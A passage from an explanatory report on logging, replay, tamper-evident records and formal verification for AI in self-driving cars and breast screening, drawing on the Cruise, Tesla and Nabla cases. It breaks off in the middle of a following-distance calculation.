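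A fuller log lets engineers replay the decision. They load the same version of the model, give it the recorded input and check whether it produces the recorded output. If it does, they can change one thing at a time, such as brightening the image to see whether the label changes from "bag" to "solid object", or lowering the threshold to see whether the car would have braked. Replay shows what the model does with an input, which is often enough to find a fault, but it does not explain how the model works.

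Measuring how often a system makes errors requires log entries for uneventful cases. If a fleet keeps records only of crashes, nobody can calculate how often the software handled a similar object safely. A hospital can match its log entries with a cancer registry to calculate sensitivity for each software version or X-ray machine. A fleet operator could search its logs for objects labelled as bags and check whether the car's tyres lost pressure soon afterwards.

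### What defeats replay

Cars produce far more data than anyone can reasonably keep. Suppose a car has ten cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second at 8 megapixels each and 1.5 bytes per pixel. Together they would produce 3.6 gigabytes a second, or 13 terabytes an hour. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, the 17 million miles they drive each month would produce about 11 billion gigabytes of raw images. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing one month's images would cost about $220 million a month. Video compression greatly reduces the amount of data, but it alters the pixels, so a borderline object may get a different label in the replay.

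Mammograms are much easier to keep. A set of four uncompressed images takes up roughly 110 megabytes, so a set for each of the nearly 106,000 women in the Swedish trial would need about 12 terabytes, less than this one car would produce in an hour. Hospitals also have to keep the images for medical reasons, and US rules require mammography centres to do so for at least five years, or ten if the woman has no further mammograms there.

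Even when a log preserves the input, running the model again may not reproduce its answer, because language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. Logging the number that started the random generator helps, but may not be enough. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared server the order may depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab turned off random sampling, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. When they fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

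A third obstacle is that vendors may change their models. If a hospital uses a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor may replace the model without changing the product name. A hash of the model file identifies the old version but cannot restore it, so the vendor has to keep a copy, which costs little compared with keeping sensor data. A hospital can require this in the contract, and should probably also ask for a copy of the software that ran the model.

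End-to-end driving systems can leave less to examine, because a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions and may never produce a separate label such as "bag". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan told the UN group on automated driving in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns about reproducing decisions and finding the root cause of accidents. Engineers can still replay the model if they have its full input, so the raw sensor data matter even more.

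Keeping those data puts privacy at risk. A car's cameras record the faces and number plates of people who never agreed to it, and its location history can reveal where a passenger lives or receives medical treatment. Replacing a name or date of birth with a hash gives little protection, because a century contains only about 36,500 birth dates and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this guessing.

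### What vehicle rules require

Most cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and airbag data around a crash. It records what the car did but not what the software detected. The UN's rules for these recorders also leave out the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time of the event, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An investigator matching the recorder's data to a company's server logs therefore has to establish the time some other way.

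Automated driving needs a different device, which UN rules call a data storage system for automated driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping, requires one. The device logs when the system turned on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre, with times accurate to within a second. These records are usually enough to show whether the driver or the system was in control, but they are too coarse to reconstruct a braking decision.

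In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the car must log certain events and their times, and a more serious event, such as a collision, triggers detailed recording of the car's movements and sensor information. The recording must include images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

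| Rule | What starts a record | What it contains | Time the rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | Crash | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | 20 seconds before the crash under a 2024 amendment; previously 5 |
| California's rule for automated cars | Collision | Sensor data | At least 30 seconds before the collision, kept for three years |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26: event log | Switching on or off, leaving permitted conditions, fallback responses | Type of event and time | None for the event itself |
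| The same UN rules: detailed recording | Collision or other trigger | Movement, sensor information, images | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | No general list of fields | Logs kept for at least six months |

The seven-second window would not always cover the relevant decision. A car at 80 kilometres an hour travels about 156 metres in seven seconds. If it hits the brick, loses a tyre and strikes the barrier within that distance, the images should show the bag. If the damaged tyre fails a minute later, they will not show it unless the first impact also triggered a recording. If the car passes over the bag unharmed, there may be no detailed record. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group left near misses to a second phase because members first need to clarify what counts as a near miss and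 how recording it would improve safety. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so leaving them out loses a lot of evidence about faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

The sampling rate also affects what investigators can reconstruct. In March 2026, the UN group chose ten samples a second over two for updated event data recorders, despite industry objections about the burden. At 80 kilometres an hour, the recorder would take a reading every 2.2 metres instead of every 11. In the US, NHTSA made a similar change in its December 2024 rule. Recorders are most needed after severe crashes, but the UN group had still not agreed on fire-resistant storage by February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

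National law partly determines how long the data is kept. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, records of whether the driver or the system was in control must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Deletion protects drivers' privacy, but it prevents anyone from using older entries to look for a pattern of faults.

Neither of the new UN instruments binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the US that do not use the UN's approval system. Each country then starts its own process to bring it into national law, and may decide that it cannot do so (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, 2026).

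CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), a statement from European car-parts suppliers, objects to parts of the recording rules, warning that excessive data retention would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection is stronger against continuous recording than against the 14 seconds of images, which for the ten-camera car would take up about 50 gigabytes uncompressed and far less as ordinary video.

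Access is a more serious problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, complains that the draft gave "authorized entities" access without defining them or the legal process they must follow. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is clearer about the technology, and calls for an interface that follows a public standard and a car display that lets drivers see when the system was on. The Alliance also worries that plaintiffs could use the records against manufacturers in court. This objection is less convincing, because finding out who caused a crash is one of the main reasons to keep the records.

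### The EU AI Act and medical devices

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems in general and sets stricter rules for those it classes as high-risk. Its logging articles cover most AI systems that help diagnose patients, but they do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise its use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

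Six months is too short a time to keep logs for breast screening, because most interval cancers appear later. A hospital that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum would usually have lost the entry by the time anyone learned that a clear result was wrong. The Act also requires logs to be kept for a suitable period, which probably means several years for a screening programme, but it does not give a figure. Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and not for diagnostic systems. A biometric identification log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

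These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postpones them for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage of patients, the new date is 2 December 2027. The law has entered into force, according to a headline on ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Systems already on the market by these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group to which these articles apply directly.

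A technical standard could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, released as a draft in 2025, describes what a logging system for AI should be able to do and how to organise the information. A shared format would make it easier for a hospital to compare products or for an auditor to check several vendors with the same tools. Each developer would still have to decide which events matter for its own system.

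Medical device law focuses more on the manufacturer's records than on individual outputs. EU manufacturers must keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last one, and US manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Where FDA rules require an electronic record, the agency also requires a time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted it. These rules do not generally require anyone to log the input, model version, threshold and output for every scan, so a hospital that wants to replay a reading has to ask for such a log when it buys the system.

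### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if the company under investigation can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable by linking each entry to all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the new entry and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry. The process has four steps.

1. The system starts with an agreed value, h(0).
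2. It combines h(0) with the first entry and hashes them to get h(1).
3. It combines h(1) with the second entry to get h(2), and continues in the same way.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and someone changes the 400th, replacing "solid object 0.16" with "solid object 0.06". This changes h(400), which changes h(401) and every later hash. If the company controls the whole log, the chain alone gives no protection, because a computer can recalculate all 601 hashes in a fraction of a second. But if the regulator already holds the original h(1000), it will see that the altered log ends in a different hash and know that something has changed.

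The protection covers entries only up to the last hash sent outside the company. If the regulator holds h(900), someone could still rewrite entries 901 to 1,000. Sending hashes every minute instead of every day reduces this gap and adds little data, since each hash is only 32 bytes. A company could also keep two versions of a log and send hashes from one to the regulator and from the other to an insurer. The regulator and insurer can detect this by comparing the hashes they received.

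Privacy law may require a hospital to delete an image that the log refers to. If the log entry contains the image itself, deleting it makes the chain impossible to check from that point. If the entry contains only the image's hash, the chain remains valid after the deletion, but nobody can replay that reading.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, including those caused by a wrong clock, a dirty camera or badly written software. It also can't reveal an event that the system never logged. If the system writes an entry every second, investigators can spot an interruption, but not an event that the system left out while it was running. Independent records are a better check. If a hospital's archive contains 10,000 mammograms and the AI log has entries for 9,988, someone needs to account for the other 12. For a car, investigators can compare the log with road cameras, phone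 data or the other vehicle's recorder. A company can also keep an accurate log and disclose only part of it, a problem that arose in investigations of Cruise and Tesla crashes.

### Proving which model ran

A mammogram reading may be logged under release 3.1 when another version produced it. Hardware attestation is a way to check which version ran. The manufacturer installs a secret key in a chip. When the system starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software and the model, and signs them with the key. The validator checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the approved version. If the system signs the hashes of each input and output in the same way, the validator can link a result to that version.

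Attestation is fast enough for routine use. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network tested language models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip. Most typical queries took less than 7% longer, and the largest models hardly slowed down. The main weakness is that the validator has to trust the chip. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. Those keys would let an attacker sign false reports. The attack required physical access to the computer. A hospital that rents a distant server may consider such access unlikely, but an investigator cannot rule it out when the company under suspicion owns the machine.

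A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a vendor prove which model produced an output without relying on trusted hardware. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the parameters without revealing them. When the model produces an output, software converts the calculation into a large set of equations and generates a proof that the committed model satisfies them for the given input. A validator can check the proof without seeing the parameters, so the vendor can keep its model secret. A vendor that used a different model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. The validator still needs to know that the commitment belongs to the version the regulator assessed.

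These proofs take much more computing than the original calculation. The 2021 paper *zkCNN* reported taking 88 seconds to prove one result from an image model with 15 million parameters, though checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. The images were only 32 pixels on each side. A full-size mammogram can have about 13,000 times as many pixels, so a proof would take about two weeks at the same rate. By 2024, *zkLLM* could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The calculation alone takes about a second or less, so proving it took roughly a thousand times as long. The models researchers could handle grew almost 900-fold in three years, and the computing needed for a proof has probably fallen further since.

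A car that makes ten decisions a second cannot wait minutes for each proof. It can instead store each input and log its hash at the time, and the company can generate a proof later for the one decision in dispute. The same approach would work for a mammogram that a patient questions two years later, provided the hospital still has the image and the vendor still has the model. Many proof systems also require developers to convert the model's decimal numbers to whole numbers, which can slightly change its outputs. The proof then applies to the converted model, so the car or hospital has to run that version.

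Both methods can establish that a given model produced a given output from a given input, but not that the camera gave an accurate picture of the road or that the output was right. If the approved model labelled the bag with the brick as an empty bag, a valid proof would confirm that it did so. A vendor could also produce valid proofs for a model that labelled every mammogram as clear.

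## What happened when investigators relied on logs

The most detailed public reconstruction of a driverless car's mistake concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that was majority-owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The following January, Cruise (2024) sent regulators the reports from two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car had moved.

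### What the Cruise logs showed

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The table gives Exponent's timeline, counted from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman, whom the Cruise car has tracked correctly for about 35 seconds |
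| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It moves forward again, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault because one wheel is turning differently from the others |
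| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

After any collision, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit. The laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place.

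The car stopped only because of the wheel fault. Otherwise it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

Investigators can learn little more than this about a misperception from a log. Exponent also concluded that losing the label "pedestrian" had not contributed to the car's decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as if it were a person. Errors in the woman's estimated position and in the map did contribute. These findings corrected a plausible first guess. Cruise's chief legal officer wrote that the main concern of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, was that the car had not distinguished a person from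 an object underneath it.

Exponent also judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. But an attentive driver would not have driven on after feeling the collision. These judgements rely on research on human reactions as well as the car's timings, so they are less certain than the timeline.

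All the data came from Cruise, and Exponent said it could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete. Many pages about the software are also blacked out in the public version of Exponent's analysis, so outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot repeat the work.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise controlled the evidence almost from the start. Police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras did show it. That video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the first briefings for officials that day.

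Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each briefing and wait for questions.

| Agency | First briefing, 3 October 2023 | Received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Saw the full video several times | Shown at the briefing |
| NHTSA | Video froze, and no one mentioned the dragging | 3 October |
| California DMV | Accounts differ about which video Cruise showed | 13 October |
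| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Telephone call, with no video and no mention of the dragging | 19 October |

The video was clear enough when it played properly, since the city officials noticed at once that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. DMV officials remembered a video that ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the whole video, but a forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. Cruise had timed its car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but it had no reliable record of what its staff had shown the regulator. Its incident database also could not show which employees had opened the photographs of the scene.

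A Cruise employee recalled calling the California Public Utilities Commission on 3 October and offering to show it the video, but the analyst who took the call denied receiving that offer. Another commission employee declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never volunteered the video to him or her, and had sent it only after a formal request.

NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its crash report form. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports, and first described it in a report on 3 November. A paralegal had drafted the first report without knowing about the dragging, and filed the second without a lawyer's review. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even hours after senior staff had learned otherwise.

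The penalties came from four authorities:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the omission and partly because of how the car had behaved.
- The utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days without a full account, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.
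- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a criminal fine of $500,000 that November, under an agreement that lets them revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that it did and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, but did not interview the regulators. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors acknowledged that NHTSA had received the full video on the same day as the first report, but this did not excuse the incomplete description.

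The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its important software updates every 90 days, along with its mileage by postcode, which the ordinary crash-reporting order leaves out.

### The missing Tesla data

The Cruise investigators knew that a recording existed, but in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the two sides disputed for years whether the company had the crucial file.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

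The plaintiffs' experts said that within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who found traces of the file on a chip from the car. Tesla later acknowledged that the file had been on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of concealing it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed that the data did not exist.

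The data supported Tesla's point that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that Autopilot was still steering, and that Tesla had let it operate on a road it was not suited to. The pedal and steering records could show what happened in the last few seconds, but the jury had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore for a driver who trusted the system too much.

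In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors did not have to give reasons, so it is unclear how much the dispute over the data influenced that sum. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

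The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found the evidence more than sufficient and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

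A more recent investigation reached a similar finding after a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. This means the driver was controlling the car's speed, but as the Florida verdict shows, that may not decide who is liable.

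### The deleted medical recordings

Investigators could eventually recover the Tesla file because a copy had survived. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported on a medical transcription tool whose audio could not be recovered. The tool transcribed conversations between doctors and patients, drafted clinical notes from them, and then erased the recordings. The French company Nabla had built it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. More than 30,000 clinicians were using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

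Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. Researchers who tested it on more than 13,000 short recordings found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts, and judged nearly 40% of those inventions harmful or concerning. One included a nonexistent medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The researchers could count these errors only because they had the audio. They did not test Nabla's version of the model, which may have a different error rate.

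Suppose a note states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the patient later denies having said so. The transcript cannot resolve the dispute if it contains the same invented sentence. The doctor probably won't remember the conversation after seeing twenty other patients. An audit log could show which model ran and when the doctor approved the note without providing any evidence of what the patient said.

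Nabla replied that it erased the audio for data safety. It said it had adapted the model to medical language, and that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It also said doctors had to edit and approve each note. Doctors can catch an obvious invention when they review a note, especially just after the visit, but a plausible invented sentence about a symptom or a dose is much easier to miss.

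In March 2025 OpenAI released transcription models with lower error rates than Whisper's. Better models should invent fewer passages, but they do not help anyone check whether a particular passage was invented. Some competing products do, by linking each statement in a note to the matching part of the recording. A clinic could keep the audio until the doctor has approved the note and then delete it. This would protect privacy fairly well and allow the most useful check, but the recording would not be available in a dispute a year later.

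### Who should hold the logs

The three cases call for different remedies. Cruise had an excellent recording but described it badly, so its regulators needed to receive the file sooner, along with a full written account. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs first had to prove that the file existed. If the car had automatically sent the police or a regulator a receipt with the file's name, time and hash, Tesla could not have overlooked the file for years. A rule on access to the audio behind the medical notes would achieve nothing unless another rule required someone to keep that audio.

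Aviation offers a model for independent custody of accident data. After a serious accident in the US, the airline must preserve the flight recorders, and the NTSB takes them and reads them in its own laboratory. The insurer Allianz has called for a similar arrangement for automated cars in Germany, with an independent trustee holding the data needed to establish whether the person or the system was driving. German carmakers have preferred to send vehicle data to their own servers and give others access from there. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the data with companies but provides for inspectors who can demand it, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information.

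Companies object to outside custody, citing privacy, trade secrets and cost. The privacy objection is strong for medical conversations and for continuous recordings of where people drive. It is weaker for crash files, because the manufacturer already holds them and a trustee would receive only a small fraction of what the cars record. A second copy gives thieves another target, so the trustee would need to encrypt it and delete it after a fixed period.

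Trade secrets justify limiting who reads a file, but not leaving the only copy with a company that may be at fault. The company could give the trustee an encrypted file and leave the key with a court. Cruise published Exponent's findings with the technical detail redacted, which shows that a partial release is possible, but the redactions also prevented outsiders from checking the findings.

Crash files are cheap enough to keep. At the storage price used in the previous section, storing 45 seconds of uncompressed images from the ten-camera car would cost about $39 a year.

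A trustee would also have to be able to read the files. Exponent used Cruise's software to display the car's data and interviewed Cruise's engineers repeatedly to interpret it. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case needed a hacker to read the data. Independent custody is therefore much less useful unless the file format is documented and the manufacturer must explain what each field means.

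## Mathematical proofs and independent safety monitors

Logs help only after something has gone wrong. Engineers can rule out some errors in advance by proving that a neural network cannot make them, or they can use a separate monitor to block errors as they happen. Both methods work well for quantities such as speed and distance, but much less well for judgments about what a camera image or a scan shows.

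### Proving that small changes do not alter the answer

Neural networks sometimes change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A network is locally robust at an input x if this cannot happen within a chosen distance e, meaning that every input in that range gets the same class as x:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i, then class(x′) = class(x)

For a scan, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 in whole steps and e is 2, each pixel can usually take five values, so an image of only 100 pixels has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ variants, too many to test one by one. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof, works with ranges of values instead.

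The main technique is bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of each pixel, calculates the lowest and highest values each first-layer node can reach, and carries these bounds through the later layers. If the lowest possible score for the original class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the network is robust at that input.

The bounds are often too loose to settle the question. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two nodes. One node outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and its answer changes if the total exceeds 1.5. Each node can output anything from 0 to 1, so bound propagation gives a total between 0 and 2, which does not rule out a change. But the two nodes can never both be positive, so the total never exceeds 1 and the answer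 never changes.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second node outputs 0, and if x is at most 0, the first node outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves that it stays below 1.5 for every value of x in the range. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds an input that changes the answer (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

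Nodes like these, called ReLUs, are very common, and each one can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. In practice, the bounds rule out one of the two states for many nodes, so the verifier does not need to split them. Larger networks tend to be harder to verify because they have more nodes to split and the bounds usually get looser with each layer.

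### ACAS Xu and later networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a method of this kind to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the speeds, directions and relative position of two aircraft, and selects one of five options: no change, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

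Because the inputs are physical measurements, the researchers could write safety properties as inequalities. They proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, a fault already suspected from simulations. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier timed out on the other four.

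Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each within a time limit of under two minutes. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
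|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier settled every question about the largest network, so difficulty depends on more than size. Some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are far smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound, and the transformer test excluded easy questions.

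The traffic sign results are the most relevant to driving. The best of the three networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but no verifier proved robustness for any of the 45 questions. In 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found a change within the permitted range that altered the answer. High average accuracy therefore does not imply local robustness.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network that sorts small photographs into ten classes was 83.5% accurate after training to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels, and 66.0% of its answers were both correct and provably robust. Training the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels reduced these figures to 57.2% and 35.5%. Few hospitals would accept such a loss of accuracy for protection against slight changes in brightness.

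Verifiers can also have bugs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. The organisers scored one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, along with 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That result deserves some suspicion because the test's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, which probably left the test unable to expose false proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check, as in machine-checked mathematics.

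### A robust answer can be wrong

Suppose an AI system gives the 54-year-old woman's mammogram a cancer score of 0.03, and a verifier proves that no change of up to 2 brightness levels can raise the score to the alarm threshold of 0.10. The negative result is robust, but it may still be wrong. If the image contains a tumour, the proof shows that the system would miss it in every copy altered within that limit, as well as in the original. A network that ignored the image altogether would be the easiest to prove robust, because its score would never change.

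To prove that the result is correct, the verifier would need a mathematical definition of a tumour in terms of pixels. Nobody can write such a definition for a tumour, or for a pedestrian, who might be crouching, pushing a bicycle or half hidden by a van. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, similarly notes that detailed requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

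Test designers avoid the problem by testing whether an answer stays the same. In the competition's object-detection test, the detector passes if it still finds the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, with a simplified detector and images only 52 pixels wide. These proofs do not show that the detector identified the object correctly or found every object in the scene.

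Another approach is to replace the missing definition with a second network that generates images. In one competition test, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the picture. The correct answer is known because the distance was an input. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. However, each proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which might not include, for example, a lorry lying on its side.

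The ranges in these proofs can also be tiny. One test for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 80 kilometres an hour travels in half a millionth of a second.

Even when engineers can write a property formally, they may choose the wrong one. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The proof software correctly found that it could be in 35 networks, but this later turned out to be acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

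### Calculating a safe following distance

Driving decisions are easier to specify than perception because they involve positions, speeds and braking. An engineer can leave the complex planning software unchanged and add a runtime monitor that checks each planned movement and brakes if the plan is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules that such a monitor can apply, called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Their rule for following another car assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind reacts late, speeds up in the meantime and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is:

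d = vᵣt + ½at² + (vᵣ + at)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

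| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time, at its original speed: 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
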